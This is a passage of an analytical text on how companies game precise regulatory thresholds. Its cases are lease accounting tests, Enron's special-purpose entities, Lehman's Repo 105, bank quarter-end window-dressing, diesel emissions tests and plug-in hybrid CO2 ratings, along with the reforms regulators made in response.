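A company that would have to pay $226,000 can get under the line by changing the contract slightly, so that $1,000 of the rent depends on how much it uses the machine. The test counts only the minimum payments. The company can also leave the contract as it is and argue for a discount rate of 8.2%, which brings the same rent down to 89.8%. The 75% test has a similar weakness, because someone must estimate how long the machine will last. A five-year lease covers 77% of a 6.5-year life but only 71% of a seven-year one.

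In a 2005 report to Congress, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the accounts of listed companies, wrote that leases clustered so that their terms "approach, but do not cross" the lines in the 1976 lease accounting standard. Many companies had begun to restructure their leases as soon as the standard came out, and lawyers, banks, insurers and accountants had since built an industry around the work. The staff thought people would think much better of the standard if it still applied to the leases of 1976. When the FASB debated its tests, it had in mind contracts that had not yet been written to avoid them, so this is a fairly pure case of Goodhart's law.

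The staff did not publish a count of leases at each percentage, as Sallee and Slemrod did for cars at each decimal, so the claim of clustering appears to rest on the staff's experience of reviewing accounts. In a sample of 100 of the largest listed companies and 100 others chosen at random, the staff found $206 billion of future payments under operating leases that the companies could not cancel, against $16 billion under capital leases. Scaling up to about 10,100 companies, they estimated that operating leases left $1.25 trillion of obligations off balance sheets.

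The estimate is rough because more than four-fifths of it comes from multiplying the $10.5 billion found at the 100 random companies by about a hundred, so a few unusual companies could have changed it substantially. The estimate also adds up future payments, whereas a balance sheet would show their present value. The staff calculated that, at a discount rate of 8%, five equal annual payments are worth about 80% of their sum and ten about 67%. On that basis, the missing debt was roughly $0.8 trillion to $1 trillion.

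Avoidance explains only part of this total. A shop that rents its premises for three years with no thought of accounting also has an operating lease. Caskey and Ozel (2021) found that companies also lease to expand their capacity to borrow, cope with volatile business and get the most from tax deductions. The $1.25 trillion is therefore the amount the rule left off balance sheets, and nobody knows how much of it companies kept off deliberately.

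The harm was probably smaller than the sum suggests, because companies disclosed the payments in the notes to their accounts. Credit-rating agencies often recalculated balance sheets to count every lease as debt, well before reforms required companies to include most leases. Investors in Enron and Lehman Brothers had much less information.

### Enron and the 3% convention

The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in late 2001, in what was then the largest corporate bankruptcy. It had relied heavily on special-purpose entities (SPEs), which are separate partnerships or companies set up for a narrow task, such as holding an investment and borrowing against it.

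A company normally has to include the debts of any entity it controls on its own balance sheet. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), by the committee of Enron directors that investigated the partnerships, explains the exception for special purpose entities (SPEs). An outside owner had to control the SPE, invest equity worth at least 3% of its assets, and keep that money at risk throughout. An SPE with $400 million of assets therefore needed $12 million of outside equity. It could borrow the other $388 million, and none of that debt would appear in the accounts of the company that had set up the SPE.

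The 3% figure was a convention. The outsider's investment had to be "substantive", and according to the SEC staff, accountants generally considered 3% enough. The figure was a weak proxy for independence. The founders of an SPE usually fixed its activities when they created it, so an outside investor with full voting control might have almost nothing left to decide.

Enron's best-known use of the rule began with a $500 million investment partnership called JEDI, which it ran jointly with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Because control was joint, Enron left JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. In November 1997 Enron wanted to buy out CalPERS so that the pension fund would invest in a larger partnership. Without a new partner, Enron would have had to bring JEDI onto its books, so it helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, form a partnership called Chewco to take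 the pension fund's place.

Chewco and another partnership, LJM1, did not qualify for the accounting treatment Enron had given them. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997, and less than a month later it filed for bankruptcy.

| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit first reported ($ million) | 105 | 703 | 893 | 979 |
| Reduction in profit ($ million) | 28 | 133 | 248 | 99 |
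| Debt added ($ million) | 711 | 561 | 685 | 628 |

Powers and colleagues called the original accounting "clearly wrong" and apparently attributed it to mistakes. Enron had tried to meet the two conditions for leaving the debt off its balance sheet, but failed. Had it met both, the same treatment would have been within the rules, and its investors would have been no better informed.

The correction also covered only a small part of what Enron had hidden. The SEC staff cite a finding by Neal Batson, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, that without its financial engineering Enron would have reported $22.1 billion of debt for 2000 instead of $10.2 billion. The correction for Chewco and LJM1 was about a twentieth of that gap. On 19 November 2001 Enron filed accounts showing about $13 billion of debt and told its bankers the same day that it owed about $38 billion.

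Some of Enron's hidden borrowing came from deals called prepays, which did not depend on a percentage test. An investment bank paid a go-between for future deliveries of a commodity, and the go-between paid Enron for future deliveries. Enron then promised to buy the commodity from the bank later, at a higher price. The deliveries cancelled out, leaving Enron with cash now and a larger payment to make later, which is a loan. Enron accounted for each contract separately and reported the cash as operating cash flow, when it should have reported it as loan proceeds. Accountants call this the unit-of-account problem. A company can exploit it whenever a rule applies to each part of an arrangement separately and nobody has to consider the parts together.

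Enron also used SPEs to conceal losses. It owned shares in a technology company, Rhythms NetConnections. The shares had risen about thirtyfold, but Enron was not yet free to sell them. An SPE with no other business agreed to protect Enron if the shares fell, but it relied on a block of Enron's own shares to pay, so it might be unable to pay if both stocks fell together. Powers and colleagues concluded that deals meant to offset losses in this way raised Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001.

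The committee could not compel outsiders to give evidence. Kopper and Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who created and managed LJM1, refused to discuss most or all of the issues. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, helped design the LJM and Chewco structures that it also checked. Enron records available to the committee show that the firm billed $5.7 million for this advice, on top of its normal audit fees.

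### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

The investment bank Lehman Brothers, which failed in September 2008, borrowed tens of billions of dollars a day through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a bank hands over securities in return for cash and agrees to buy them back soon after, with interest. This is a loan with collateral, so the bank normally keeps the securities on its balance sheet and adds the loan to its debts. Lenders typically wanted collateral worth about 2% more than the loan.

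American rules let a bank record a repo as a sale if it had given up control of the securities. Holding enough cash to buy substantially the same securities elsewhere was one sign that it had kept control. Applying this test took judgement, according to the standard, which gave collateral between 98% and 102% as the typical case in which a bank clearly kept control.

Lehman treated that illustration as a fixed limit. In deals it called Repo 105, it handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash. Lehman reasoned that it had given up control of the bonds, and so had sold them, because $100 would not buy $105 of bonds. For shares, the figure was $108. Yet Lehman still had to buy the securities back and received the income from them. It could have used the same securities in an ordinary repo, in most cases with the same lender, and the lenders did not usually ask for the extra collateral.

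The deal also had to be a true sale in law. Lehman could not find an American law firm to give that opinion, so it relied on one from a London firm under English law. When its American businesses wanted to use Repo 105, they first transferred their securities to Lehman's London arm.

The examiner whom the court appointed in Lehman's bankruptcy used a simplified balance sheet to show the effect. Suppose a bank has $800 billion of assets, including $350 billion of secured lending, and $27 billion of shareholders' equity. Its net leverage, which leaves out the secured lending, is

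(800 − 350) / 27 ≈ 16.7

The bank now raises $50 billion through Repo 105. Its securities fall and its cash rises by $50 billion, so the ratio doesn't change. The bank then uses the cash to repay other debts, which cuts its assets to $750 billion and the ratio to 14.8. An ordinary repo would have left the ratio unchanged, because one debt would have replaced another. Lehman typically reversed the deals seven to ten days later, once the new quarter had begun.

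| End of quarter | Repo 105 deals | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had noted that anything that moved the leverage ratio by 0.1 was usually material. Repo 105 lowered it by 1.7 to 1.9. Lehman was reducing its leverage even without these deals, but from a higher level than it told investors. Between February and May 2008 the reported ratio fell by 3.3, and without Repo 105 it would have fallen by 3.4.

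The examiner found very little evidence that Repo 105 had any purpose except improving the accounts. Ordinary repos would have raised the same money more cheaply. At the end of February 2008, the head of one trading group asked a colleague to remove another $2 billion from the balance sheet, through Repo 105 or real sales, and added, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." An executive who soon became Lehman's president called Repo 105 "another drug we r on". Lehman had capped its total use at $25 billion, but use reached about twice that. Another internal guideline limited month-end use to 120% of the daily average. The examiner could see no reason for such limits except to keep the deals from attracting attention.

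The examiner did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with the accounting standard. Lehman had told investors that it treated all repos as loans, and had never disclosed that Repo 105 was an exception. The examiner found enough evidence to support claims against the chief executive and three finance chiefs for breach of duty, and against Ernst & Young for professional negligence. These findings were not verdicts, but they suggest that meeting a numerical test gives limited protection when a company also has a general duty not to mislead.

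Lehman took advantage of the calendar as well as the collateral test. Investors saw its balance sheet only at the end of each quarter, and Lehman knew those dates exactly, as Volkswagen knew the test cycle. Regulators could weaken the incentive to shrink the balance sheet on those dates by averaging a bank's figures over the quarter, as some later did. The FASB addressed the collateral test in *Reconsideration of Effective Control for Repurchase Agreements* (2011). Accounting Today's *FASB changes rules on repos* explains that the board stopped considering a firm's ability to buy back the securities when assessing control, so extra collateral no longer helped a firm record a loan as a sale.

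By late 2007 Lehman's staff believed that theirs was the last large investment bank still doing such deals. One former executive recalled that Lehman began them in about 2001, after learning that its rivals were doing something similar. The examiner did not verify whether other banks had used such deals and then stopped. If they had, they stopped while the same standard still allowed Lehman to continue, so the gap in the standard can't by itself explain why Lehman did.

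Case files like these show how a structure worked, what it cost and often why managers wanted it. Bunching studies rarely show any of this. But investigators opened these files because the companies had collapsed. Courts don't appoint examiners for healthy companies that used a similar structure, or for those that considered one and declined. The files therefore can't show how common such conduct was, or whether managers would have behaved better under a vaguer rule.

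### What auditors saw

Auditors see many more attempts to manage earnings, or steer reported profit towards a figure that managers want, than investigators do. These include ordinary attempts that never reach a court. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley surveyed 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms for *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (2002). The auditors described 515 attempts that they believed clients had made. The same researchers sorted these by type in *How Are Earnings Managed?* (2003), and the main groups included the timing of expenses and of revenue.

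Managers were more likely to structure a transaction to satisfy a standard when the standard was precise, and more likely to leave the transaction alone and press for a favourable judgement when it was imprecise. Auditors were less likely to insist on a correction when managers matched their method to the standard in this way.

| | Precise standard | Imprecise standard |
|---|---|---|
| Manager structures the transaction | Attempts more likely, corrections less likely | Attempts less likely, corrections more likely |
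| Manager does not structure it | Attempts less likely, corrections more likely | Attempts more likely, corrections less likely |

Leases show why an auditor might accept structuring. If a company has negotiated payments worth 89.8% of a machine's value and has calculated that percentage accurately, the auditor has nothing to correct.

Accounting for lawsuits is an example of the other kind of standard. A company had to record a loss from a lawsuit if the loss was "probable" and it could estimate the amount. The SEC staff observed that accountants interpreted "probable" differently, though all put it well above 50%. A company with a 70% chance of losing could argue that its loss was only "reasonably possible", which meant it had to disclose the lawsuit in the notes but not record a liability. It could do this without restructuring anything, and its auditor would struggle to prove it wrong.

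If the auditors' accounts are typical, replacing a precise standard with a vague one would change how managers steer reported profits but might not do much to stop them. Firms would at least save the cost of structuring transactions to fit the rule, which in Lehman's case included paying more than necessary for its loans. Their financial statements could still mislead investors just as much.

The auditors in the survey all worked for one firm, chose which experiences to describe, and could describe only the attempts they had noticed. Nelson and colleagues also had no count of the occasions when managers made no attempt, so their data can show which methods go with which standards, but not whether precise or vague standards attract more attempts overall.

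### Giving executives a vaguer standard

An experiment can address that question more directly, because the researcher decides which standard each person works under. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments with chief financial officers. They compared decisions under a more precise standard with decisions under a less precise one. They also compared companies with a strong audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the accounts, with companies with a weak one.

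The executives were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in a way that flatters the company, under the less precise standard, and they agreed with each other more. A strong audit committee made aggressive reporting less likely under the precise standard but had no effect under the less precise one.

The greater agreement is surprising, since people usually defend precise rules by saying they make companies report alike. One possible explanation is that when a deal falls just short of a line, a precise rule gives an executive two defensible answers. Some executives follow the number and others follow the economic reality. Without the number, only the second answer is easy to defend. The result for audit committees is harder to interpret, because a committee may have no influence over a judgement call, or there may have been little aggressive reporting left for it to prevent.

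These experiments are the best evidence here that the wording of a standard changes behaviour, because the other differences between real companies can't explain the result. The effect is less certain outside the laboratory. Executives answering a researcher's questions don't risk losing a bonus or being sued. Enron and Lehman also had auditors, lawyers and banks to help them, and an experiment on individual decisions can't reproduce years of collective effort to find a way round a rule. People who work with a vague standard for a decade may also learn what they can get away with.

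### The case for precise rules

Companies and auditors have often asked for precise rules. The SEC staff attributed the many bright lines and exceptions in American accounting to such requests. Supporters argue that precise rules limit managers' discretion, make accounts easier to compare and check, and reduce lawsuits.

A precise rule makes it easy to check that each company applied the test correctly, but it can still produce accounts that an investor can't compare. Under the lease rule, two companies with almost identical leases, at 89% and 90%, reported completely different debts. A company that rented a building for one month and a company that rented it for ten years could both report no debt.

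The argument about lawsuits is stronger. An auditor who accepted a lease at 89.8% can show a court the calculation, but one who accepted a judgement about what was "probable" has to defend it years later to people who know the outcome. Fear of such lawsuits might make auditors stricter, which would help investors, or it might make them copy the rest of the industry. Precise rules don't give complete protection. The SEC staff pointed out, citing a court case, that a company can follow accounting rules without having acted in good faith.

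According to Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting*, a 2016 working paper by Gao, Sapra and Xue found that a principle works best when there is enough evidence about a company's accounts, but a fixed rule is better at preventing manipulation when the evidence is weak. This makes sense, because an auditor who can't check a manager's claims is in no position to overrule the manager's judgement. The result comes from a mathematical model, so it depends on assumptions about how managers and auditors behave. The executives in the experiments did not face this choice. The result still seems a better guide than a general preference for principles or fixed rules, since some transactions are much easier to check than others.

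The SEC staff wanted what they called objectives-oriented standards, which state their purpose clearly, avoid percentage tests and contain enough detail for people to apply them consistently. They expected this to be difficult, because companies and auditors constantly ask for more guidance and more exceptions. The history of the 3% and 105 figures supports this expectation, since it suggests that the people applying a standard may well supply a number if the standard setter leaves one out. Accountants settled on 3% as a working definition of a "substantive" investment, and Lehman derived 105 from an illustration in a standard that called for judgement.

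## What regulators changed, and what happened next

In 2019, fourteen years after the SEC staff asked for lease rules without percentage tests, listed companies began to apply two new standards that removed most of the reward for keeping a lease at 89%, just under the old limit. Bank supervisors and vehicle regulators have tried other changes, including daily averages, road tests and charges that rise gradually. Most of these worked to some extent, but most also gave firms a new target to design for.

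### Counting nearly every lease as debt

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose rules apply in most countries outside the United States, issued IFRS 16, and the FASB issued ASC 842. Under both standards, a company that leases a machine must record the present value of its payments as a debt, whatever share of the machine's value that is. For the $1,000,000 machine on a five-year lease, raising the rent from $225,000 to $226,000 a year used to add $902,352 to the company's reported debt and now adds about $4,000.

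The IASB estimated in 2016 that listed companies had almost $3 trillion of lease commitments off their balance sheets. EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on accounting, later asked companies and investors how IFRS 16 was working, and most respondents thought it had made accounts clearer by bringing most leases onto the balance sheet. Disclosure Hub's *Post-implementation review of IFRS 16* (2025) gives the IASB's summary of feedback from investors and other users of accounts, most of whom found it easier under IFRS 16 to judge how much companies had borrowed, particularly in retail, airlines and telecommunications.

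These are opinions, and an investor who already read the notes to the accounts may have learned little. EFRAG's respondents also complained of high costs. *FASB Issues Post-Implementation Review Report for Its Leases Standard* (Garwood, 2025) describes a similar result in the United States, where investors got better information but companies had more work than expected. The IASB (2026) expected to publish the results of its own review in the last quarter of 2026.

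A company can still shrink the debt by changing the contract. The table shows four versions of the same lease at $225,000 a year, discounted at 8%.

| Contract | Debt on the balance sheet |
|---|---|
| Five years, fixed rent | $898,360 |
| Five years, with half the rent depending on use | $449,180 |
| Three years, with an option to extend for two more | $579,847, or $898,360 if the company is "reasonably certain" to extend |
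| One year, with an option to renew | None, unless the company is "reasonably certain" to renew |

A shorter lease can be legitimate. A company that can leave after three years does owe less, and without an option to extend, it risks the owner raising the rent or finding another tenant. The shorter lease becomes structuring when both sides expect it to run for five years anyway. Auditors then have to decide what "reasonably certain" means, a judgment much like deciding whether a company will "probably" lose a lawsuit.

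It is unclear whether companies have shortened their leases since 2019. EFRAG collected opinions, which can't settle the question, and a simple comparison of lease lengths before and after would be distorted by the pandemic, which disrupted the market for shops and offices a year after the standards took effect. A better test would be whether leases cluster at exactly 12 months, because both standards exempt leases of 12 months or less.

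The old percentages survive in the United States, where companies still sort their leases into two types. The FASB replaced 75% and 90% with the phrases "major part" and "substantially all", but added guidance that 75% and 90% would be a reasonable way to interpret them. Companies now have much less reason to aim for those numbers, because a lease's type affects how they report the expense but not whether the debt appears on the balance sheet.

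### Averaging a bank's figures over the quarter

Lehman shrank its balance sheet for a few days at the end of each quarter. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced a minimum ratio of capital to total exposures, called the leverage ratio. Repos count towards those exposures, so a bank can raise its ratio by cutting its repos just before the reporting date, a practice supervisors call window-dressing.

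Countries applied the ratio differently, which gives researchers a useful comparison. American Banker's *Banks may be using Lehman-style trick to disguise their debt* reported that the United States and Britain required daily averages, while France, Germany and Switzerland used the period-end figure. It quoted a warning from the Bank for International Settlements that the ratio "may end up being met only four times a year".

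*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) reviews the evidence. It cites a study by Bassi and colleagues, which found that EU banks' repos fell by about 12.5% in the last few days of a quarter. Another study, by Aldasoro and colleagues, found that EU banks withdrew from the repo market significantly more than banks in places that required banks to report averages. This difference is good evidence that the reporting rule matters, because an ordinary seasonal dip in demand should affect both groups, although banks in different countries also differ in other ways.

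Suppose a bank cuts its repos by 12.5% for the last four of a quarter's 63 trading days. A quarter-end reading falls by 12.5%, but a daily average falls by only

12.5% × 4 / 63 ≈ 0.8%

To lower the average by 12.5%, the bank would have to hold fewer repos all quarter, which is a real reduction in borrowing.

Averaging works only for the figures it includes. FI Desk's *BIS targets liquidity cliff in repo* explains that British banks average daily figures for their on-balance-sheet assets but only monthly figures for their off-balance-sheet exposures, such as promises to lend. Banks could still time those exposures around twelve dates a year, although the article gives no evidence that they do.

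The EU took a milder approach. In 2019 the Basel Committee asked banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar deals alongside the usual quarter-end figures. Large EU banks must now report both quarterly averages and daily amounts, according to a blog post by the ECB, the euro area's central bank. Disclosure lets supervisors and investors see dips in repos at the end of a quarter, but they still have to act on them. The same post shows that repos at 23 large banks fell clearly at year-end between 2014 and 2023, sometimes by more than 20% of the third-quarter amount.

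Year-end falls also have other causes, because several rules use year-end figures. One of them sets extra capital requirements for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. Supervisors score each bank on 13 indicators and sort the scores into buckets with fixed thresholds. Crossing a threshold changes a bank's capital requirement by 0.5% to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and banks know the measurement date in advance.

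To separate window-dressing from the Christmas lull, Naylor and colleagues compared banks close to a threshold with banks further away, before and after the rule began in 2016. Their data covered 70 large banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. The two groups behaved much alike before the rule, but afterwards the banks close to a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end.

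The researchers attribute a reduction of about €30 trillion a year to the rule, roughly 5% of the world total and about half of the year-end fall. That figure is the face value on which banks calculate payments, not money at risk. The reduction is still remarkable because this indicator makes up only 6.67% of a bank's score. The results for repos pointed the same way but were less robust.

The reductions also changed which banks were subject to the rule. A study of EU banks cited by Naylor and colleagues estimated that up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 than they would have had based on other quarter-ends, and that three stayed off the G-SIB list. In March 2024 the Basel Committee published possible measures against the practice. It had corrected the leverage-ratio disclosures five years earlier but left the G-SIB rule on year-end data, so banks still had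 a reason to shrink in December.

### Taking diesels onto the road

Vehicle regulators' tests covered enough time, but software could recognise them. After the truck-engine settlements of 1998, American regulators began to apply a not-to-exceed limit, which DieselNet, a technical reference site, describes as a ceiling on emissions across a zone of engine speeds and loads that drivers would normally use. An engine that switched to dirtier settings at highway speed would now break the limit in ordinary driving.

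However, the zone left out low loads, below about 30% of the engine's maximum torque and power, which are common in city traffic. An ICCT analysis of 160 road tests, summarised by Automotive World, covered 26 engine families from eight manufacturers, all certified to 0.2 grams of NOx per unit of engine work between 2010 and 2016. The engines averaged 0.18 grams inside the zone but 0.42 over whole routes, more than twice the limit. The official evaluation used less than 10% of the data.

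That gap could have arisen without cheating. The catalysts that break down NOx work poorly when the exhaust is cool, as it is in slow traffic, and the rule gave manufacturers little reason to spend money keeping the catalysts warm. DieselNet reports that low-load driving could account for more than half of a truck's NOx over a working day.

In December 2022 the EPA adopted a replacement for the zone test, starting with model year 2027 engines. Inspectors would instead judge emissions over moving windows of driving time. Engines would also have to pass a new low-load laboratory cycle, according to ICCT's *U.S. Heavy-Duty NOx Standards* (2023). Regulators addressed the gap in city driving more than two decades after the one in highway driving.

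Truck engines became much cleaner in the meantime. The limit in 1998 was 4 grams, so an engine emitting 0.42 grams was about 90% cleaner than one that just met the old limit. Most of this improvement probably came from the tighter limit and the new catalysts it required. The effect of the road limit is much harder to isolate.

The EU went further. Between 2017 and 2019 it phased in Real Driving Emissions tests, in which a technician attaches a portable instrument to a car and drives it on public roads, as the West Virginia engineers had done. Traffic, weather and route vary from one drive to the next, so software can't detect the test by comparing the car's speed with a stored curve. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, the Commission had been working on such tests since 2007, eight years before the Volkswagen scandal.

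The EU let cars on the road emit up to a multiple of the laboratory limit, called a tolerance factor. According to the ICCT, the first factor was 2.1, which raised the limit from 80 milligrams per kilometre to 168. The EU later lowered the factor to 1.43 (114 milligrams) and, for newly approved models from 2023, to 1.1 (88 milligrams). The official reason for a tolerance was that portable instruments are less accurate and road conditions vary. Paris, Brussels and Madrid argued in court that the Commission had loosened a limit set by legislators. They won in 2018 but lost on appeal in 2022 because the higher court held that the cities had no standing to sue.

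NOx emissions fell substantially. According to the ICCT, some Euro 5 diesels had almost met their limit on the road before the change, while others had exceeded it elevenfold. The ICCT's *Reassessing NOx emissions from diesel cars* (2023) examined about 1,400 official tests of diesels that regulators had approved before road testing. In about 42% of the tests, NOx was so high that the ICCT considered a prohibited defeat device almost certainly present.

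Researchers at TU Dresden, a German university, used roadside measurements of exhaust from passing cars across Europe from 2013 to 2023. They concluded that road testing "finally brought NOx emissions from diesel cars into line with requirements" (TU Dresden, 2025). The diesels that governments tested after the scandal had averaged more than six times their limit. A drop to 2.1 times the limit would be a reduction of about two-thirds, and a drop to the limit itself would be a reduction of more than 80%.

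The timing points strongly to the road test as the cause, although other things changed at the same time, including the risk of prosecution and the reputation of diesel. The TU Dresden researchers note that for a long time before the road test, NOx from new diesels had risen even as the limits tightened under the old test.

The road test also has limits, including ranges of temperature and altitude and a cap on how hard the technician may drive. A maker could weaken the emission controls just outside these limits, as some appear to have done with the laboratory test's 17 °C limit. Roadside instruments offer some protection because they measure cars that nobody has prepared for a test. But they record each car for less than a second, so they are more useful for assessing a fleet than for detecting weakened controls in one model on a cold day.

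Euro 7, the next set of European standards, began to apply on 29 November 2026, as Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) reported that day. According to The Portugal Brief's *From 29 November, Europe Starts Counting the Particles* (2026), it covers newly approved models first and all new cars a year later, and it adds limits on particles from brakes and tyres and a minimum for electric-car battery durability. For cars, it largely keeps the Euro 6 exhaust limits but requires on-board equipment that monitors exhaust emissions during use. If that equipment works, a maker would have to defeat a monitor that runs on every trip, but there are no results yet.

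### Disclosure, surveillance and larger fines

Since 2016, carmakers have had to give European approval authorities a confidential description of each way their software alters emission controls, with reasons. American regulators had required something similar for much longer, but Volkswagen left out the software it used to cheat on emissions tests. Disclosure can't stop a firm that is willing to lie, and a firm that does disclose may claim that it limits emission controls to a convenient temperature range to protect the engine.

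A disclosure requirement mainly helps with enforcement. A regulator that finds an undisclosed strategy doesn't have to prove what the engineers intended, a question on which the English High Court heard months of technical evidence. Cummins's 2024 settlement, for example, covered about 630,000 trucks with alleged defeat devices and another 330,000 whose software included emission strategies the company had not disclosed. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing.

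In surveillance testing, officials test cars already on sale instead of relying on a sample the maker provides. An EU law that took effect in September 2020 requires national authorities to test a minimum number of vehicles each year, roughly one for every 40,000 newly registered. The European Commission can also run its own tests and fine a maker up to €30,000 per car. To check fuel-economy claims, national authorities must also verify official carbon dioxide (CO₂) values by testing vehicles in use, according to a Commission report on EU Monitor.

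In the model of a car near a tax line, raising the fine from $10,000 to $30,000 per car lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 9.5% to about 3.2%. Actual penalties have risen too, from about $64 an engine in 1998 to roughly $1,700 a truck in the Cummins settlement. The smaller penalty evidently didn't keep Cummins from facing a later case, but we can't tell from one company's record whether a larger penalty would have.

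The evidence for these three measures is much weaker than for road testing. Europe introduced them within a few years of road testing, so the fall in NOx doesn't show how much each contributed.

### A slope with the wrong number on it

Like Japan's fuel-economy standards for 2030, the EU's CO₂ rules use a slope instead of steps. If the average official CO₂ of a carmaker's new cars exceeds its target, the carmaker pays €95 per gram over for each car it registered. In *Good on Paper*, a pseudonymous analysis, LeRaffl (2026) gives the example of a carmaker that sells a million cars, misses its target by 5 grams and owes €475 million.

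Under such a charge, each gram of CO₂ cut from a car's official figure saves money, even if the car emits no less on the road. Laboratory tests still determine that figure, but in 2017 the EU replaced the old procedure with one called WLTP, which imitates real driving more closely. Petrol and diesel cars now use about 20% more fuel on the road than their official ratings, according to *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (Plötz, Gnann and colleagues, 2026). The gap in 2017 was 39%, although the two figures come from different kinds of data.

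The EU planned to use carmakers' early WLTP results as the baseline for later targets. In 2018 the Commission found signs that some carmakers were declaring figures that were too high, which would have made the later targets easier to meet. The EU responded by using measured values instead of declared ones.

Plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine and a battery that owners can charge, leave a much larger gap. Testers measure CO₂ once with the battery running down and once with it empty, and combine the results using a utility factor, an assumption about how much driving people do in battery mode.

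official CO₂ = u × (CO₂ in battery mode) + (1 − u) × (CO₂ in engine mode)

Suppose a car emits almost nothing in battery mode and 160 grams per kilometre in engine mode, as in LeRaffl's example. Its rating is 40 grams if u, the share of distance assumed to be driven in battery mode, is 75%, and 120 grams if u is 25%.

The official assumption greatly understated emissions. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry meters that record their fuel use, and T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports data from 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024. They averaged 145 grams on the road and 24 in official tests. For a carmaker already over its target, rating a 145-gram car at 24 grams saves 121 × €95, or about €11,500 per car. The plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less than conventional cars, which emitted 169 grams.

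T&E campaigns for stricter car rules, but the figures are official, and independent researchers reported similar ones for earlier years. The gap has also been growing. The Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds* reports that road emissions were 3.5 times the official figure in 2021 and 4.9 times in 2023.

Much of this is because owners rarely plug in. Drivers covered only 27% of their distance on electricity, while the official figures assumed 84%. Charging more often would help only partly, because the engine also runs in battery mode when a driver needs extra power. In data from about a million cars, Plötz and colleagues found that even cars that spent nearly all their time in battery mode used about 2.8 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres.

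Carmakers didn't need a defeat device to benefit. Regulators chose the utility factor, and makers designed and sold cars that did well under it.

The EU decided to correct the factor in two steps. The table shows the assumed shares for a car with a 60-kilometre range, from T&E (2025), and the remaining gap that Plötz and colleagues calculated for real plug-in hybrids. The middle column applies the shares to the 160-gram example.

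| Rule | Assumed share in battery mode | Rating of the example car | Extra fuel used on the road, compared with the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | Over 80% | Under 32 g/km | Over 300% |
| First correction, from 2025 | 54% | 74 g/km | About 100% |
| Second correction, planned for 2027 | 34% | 106 g/km | About 40% |

Plötz and colleagues calculated the last column by applying each rule to cars registered between 2021 and 2023. It shows how much more accurate the ratings would become, not whether the cars would improve. They found that even the second correction would be too small to reduce the gap to the 20% seen in conventional cars.

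Makers responded to the first correction by giving upgraded models a longer electric range, which offset three-quarters of the rise in official CO₂, according to T&E's October 2026 report *Still smoking*. A longer range really does help drivers who charge. But range is also the input to the utility factor, and the report attributes the widening gap largely to a shift to heavier, more powerful, longer-range cars whose electric motors are too weak. Some of that offset may therefore be another improvement that exists just in the official figures. Only fuel data from the upgraded cars can show how much.

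The second correction was due to apply to newly approved models on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed to postpone it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports the Commission's argument that the delay would give carmakers time to invest and would encourage longer ranges. Germany's car-industry association welcomed the proposal. From 2030, the Commission would regularly update the factor using real driving data.

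The proposal still has to go through the EU's adoption process, and member states or the European Parliament may object, according to Potter in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. LeRaffl gives 8 December 2026 as the date of a committee vote.

If the freeze passes, it will reintroduce a notch into a smooth charge. Plötz and colleagues estimate that plug-in hybrids with a 100-kilometre range would average 53 grams under the first correction and 73 under the second. If the difference is about the same at 80 kilometres, a maker over its target would save about €1,900 per car (20 grams × €95) by raising the range from 79 to 80. Judging by the evidence from Japanese vehicle weights and American fuel-economy ratings, new models will very likely cluster at or just above 80 kilometres.

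The effect on emissions would probably be modest. Using German projections, Plötz and colleagues estimated that dropping the second correction would add 7 million tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2045, and that cancelling both corrections would add 23 to 25 million. The Commission's proposal is narrower than either scenario, since it exempts only longer-range cars and ends in 2030.

Other governments can also undo a corrected rating, which is hard to introduce once people's taxes depend on the old one. Britain taxes company cars according to their official CO₂ emissions, so the revised figures would have raised drivers' bills. Autocar's *UK PHEVs set to avoid Europe-wide CO2 rises* reports that the government planned an "easement" to keep the tax advantage of plug-in hybrids.

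### Matching the repair to the route

Road tests and daily averages address false readings, but they don't stop a maker from moving a vehicle into an easier category. A sloped limit gives makers less reason to make wasteful last-minute changes to a product, but it doesn't fix a misleading test. The table includes the 2006 American redefinition of light trucks, which ended the Chrysler PT Cruiser's advantage.

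| Countermeasure | Route it addresses | What firms can still do | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road tests for diesel cars | Reading | Weaken controls outside the test's temperature and altitude ranges | Strong for lower NOx, though enforcement changed too |
| Not-to-exceed zone for trucks | Reading | Emit more at low loads | Moderate; whole-route NOx was still twice the limit |
| Daily averages for banks | Reading | Time any exposure that supervisors sample less often | Fairly strong, from comparisons between countries |
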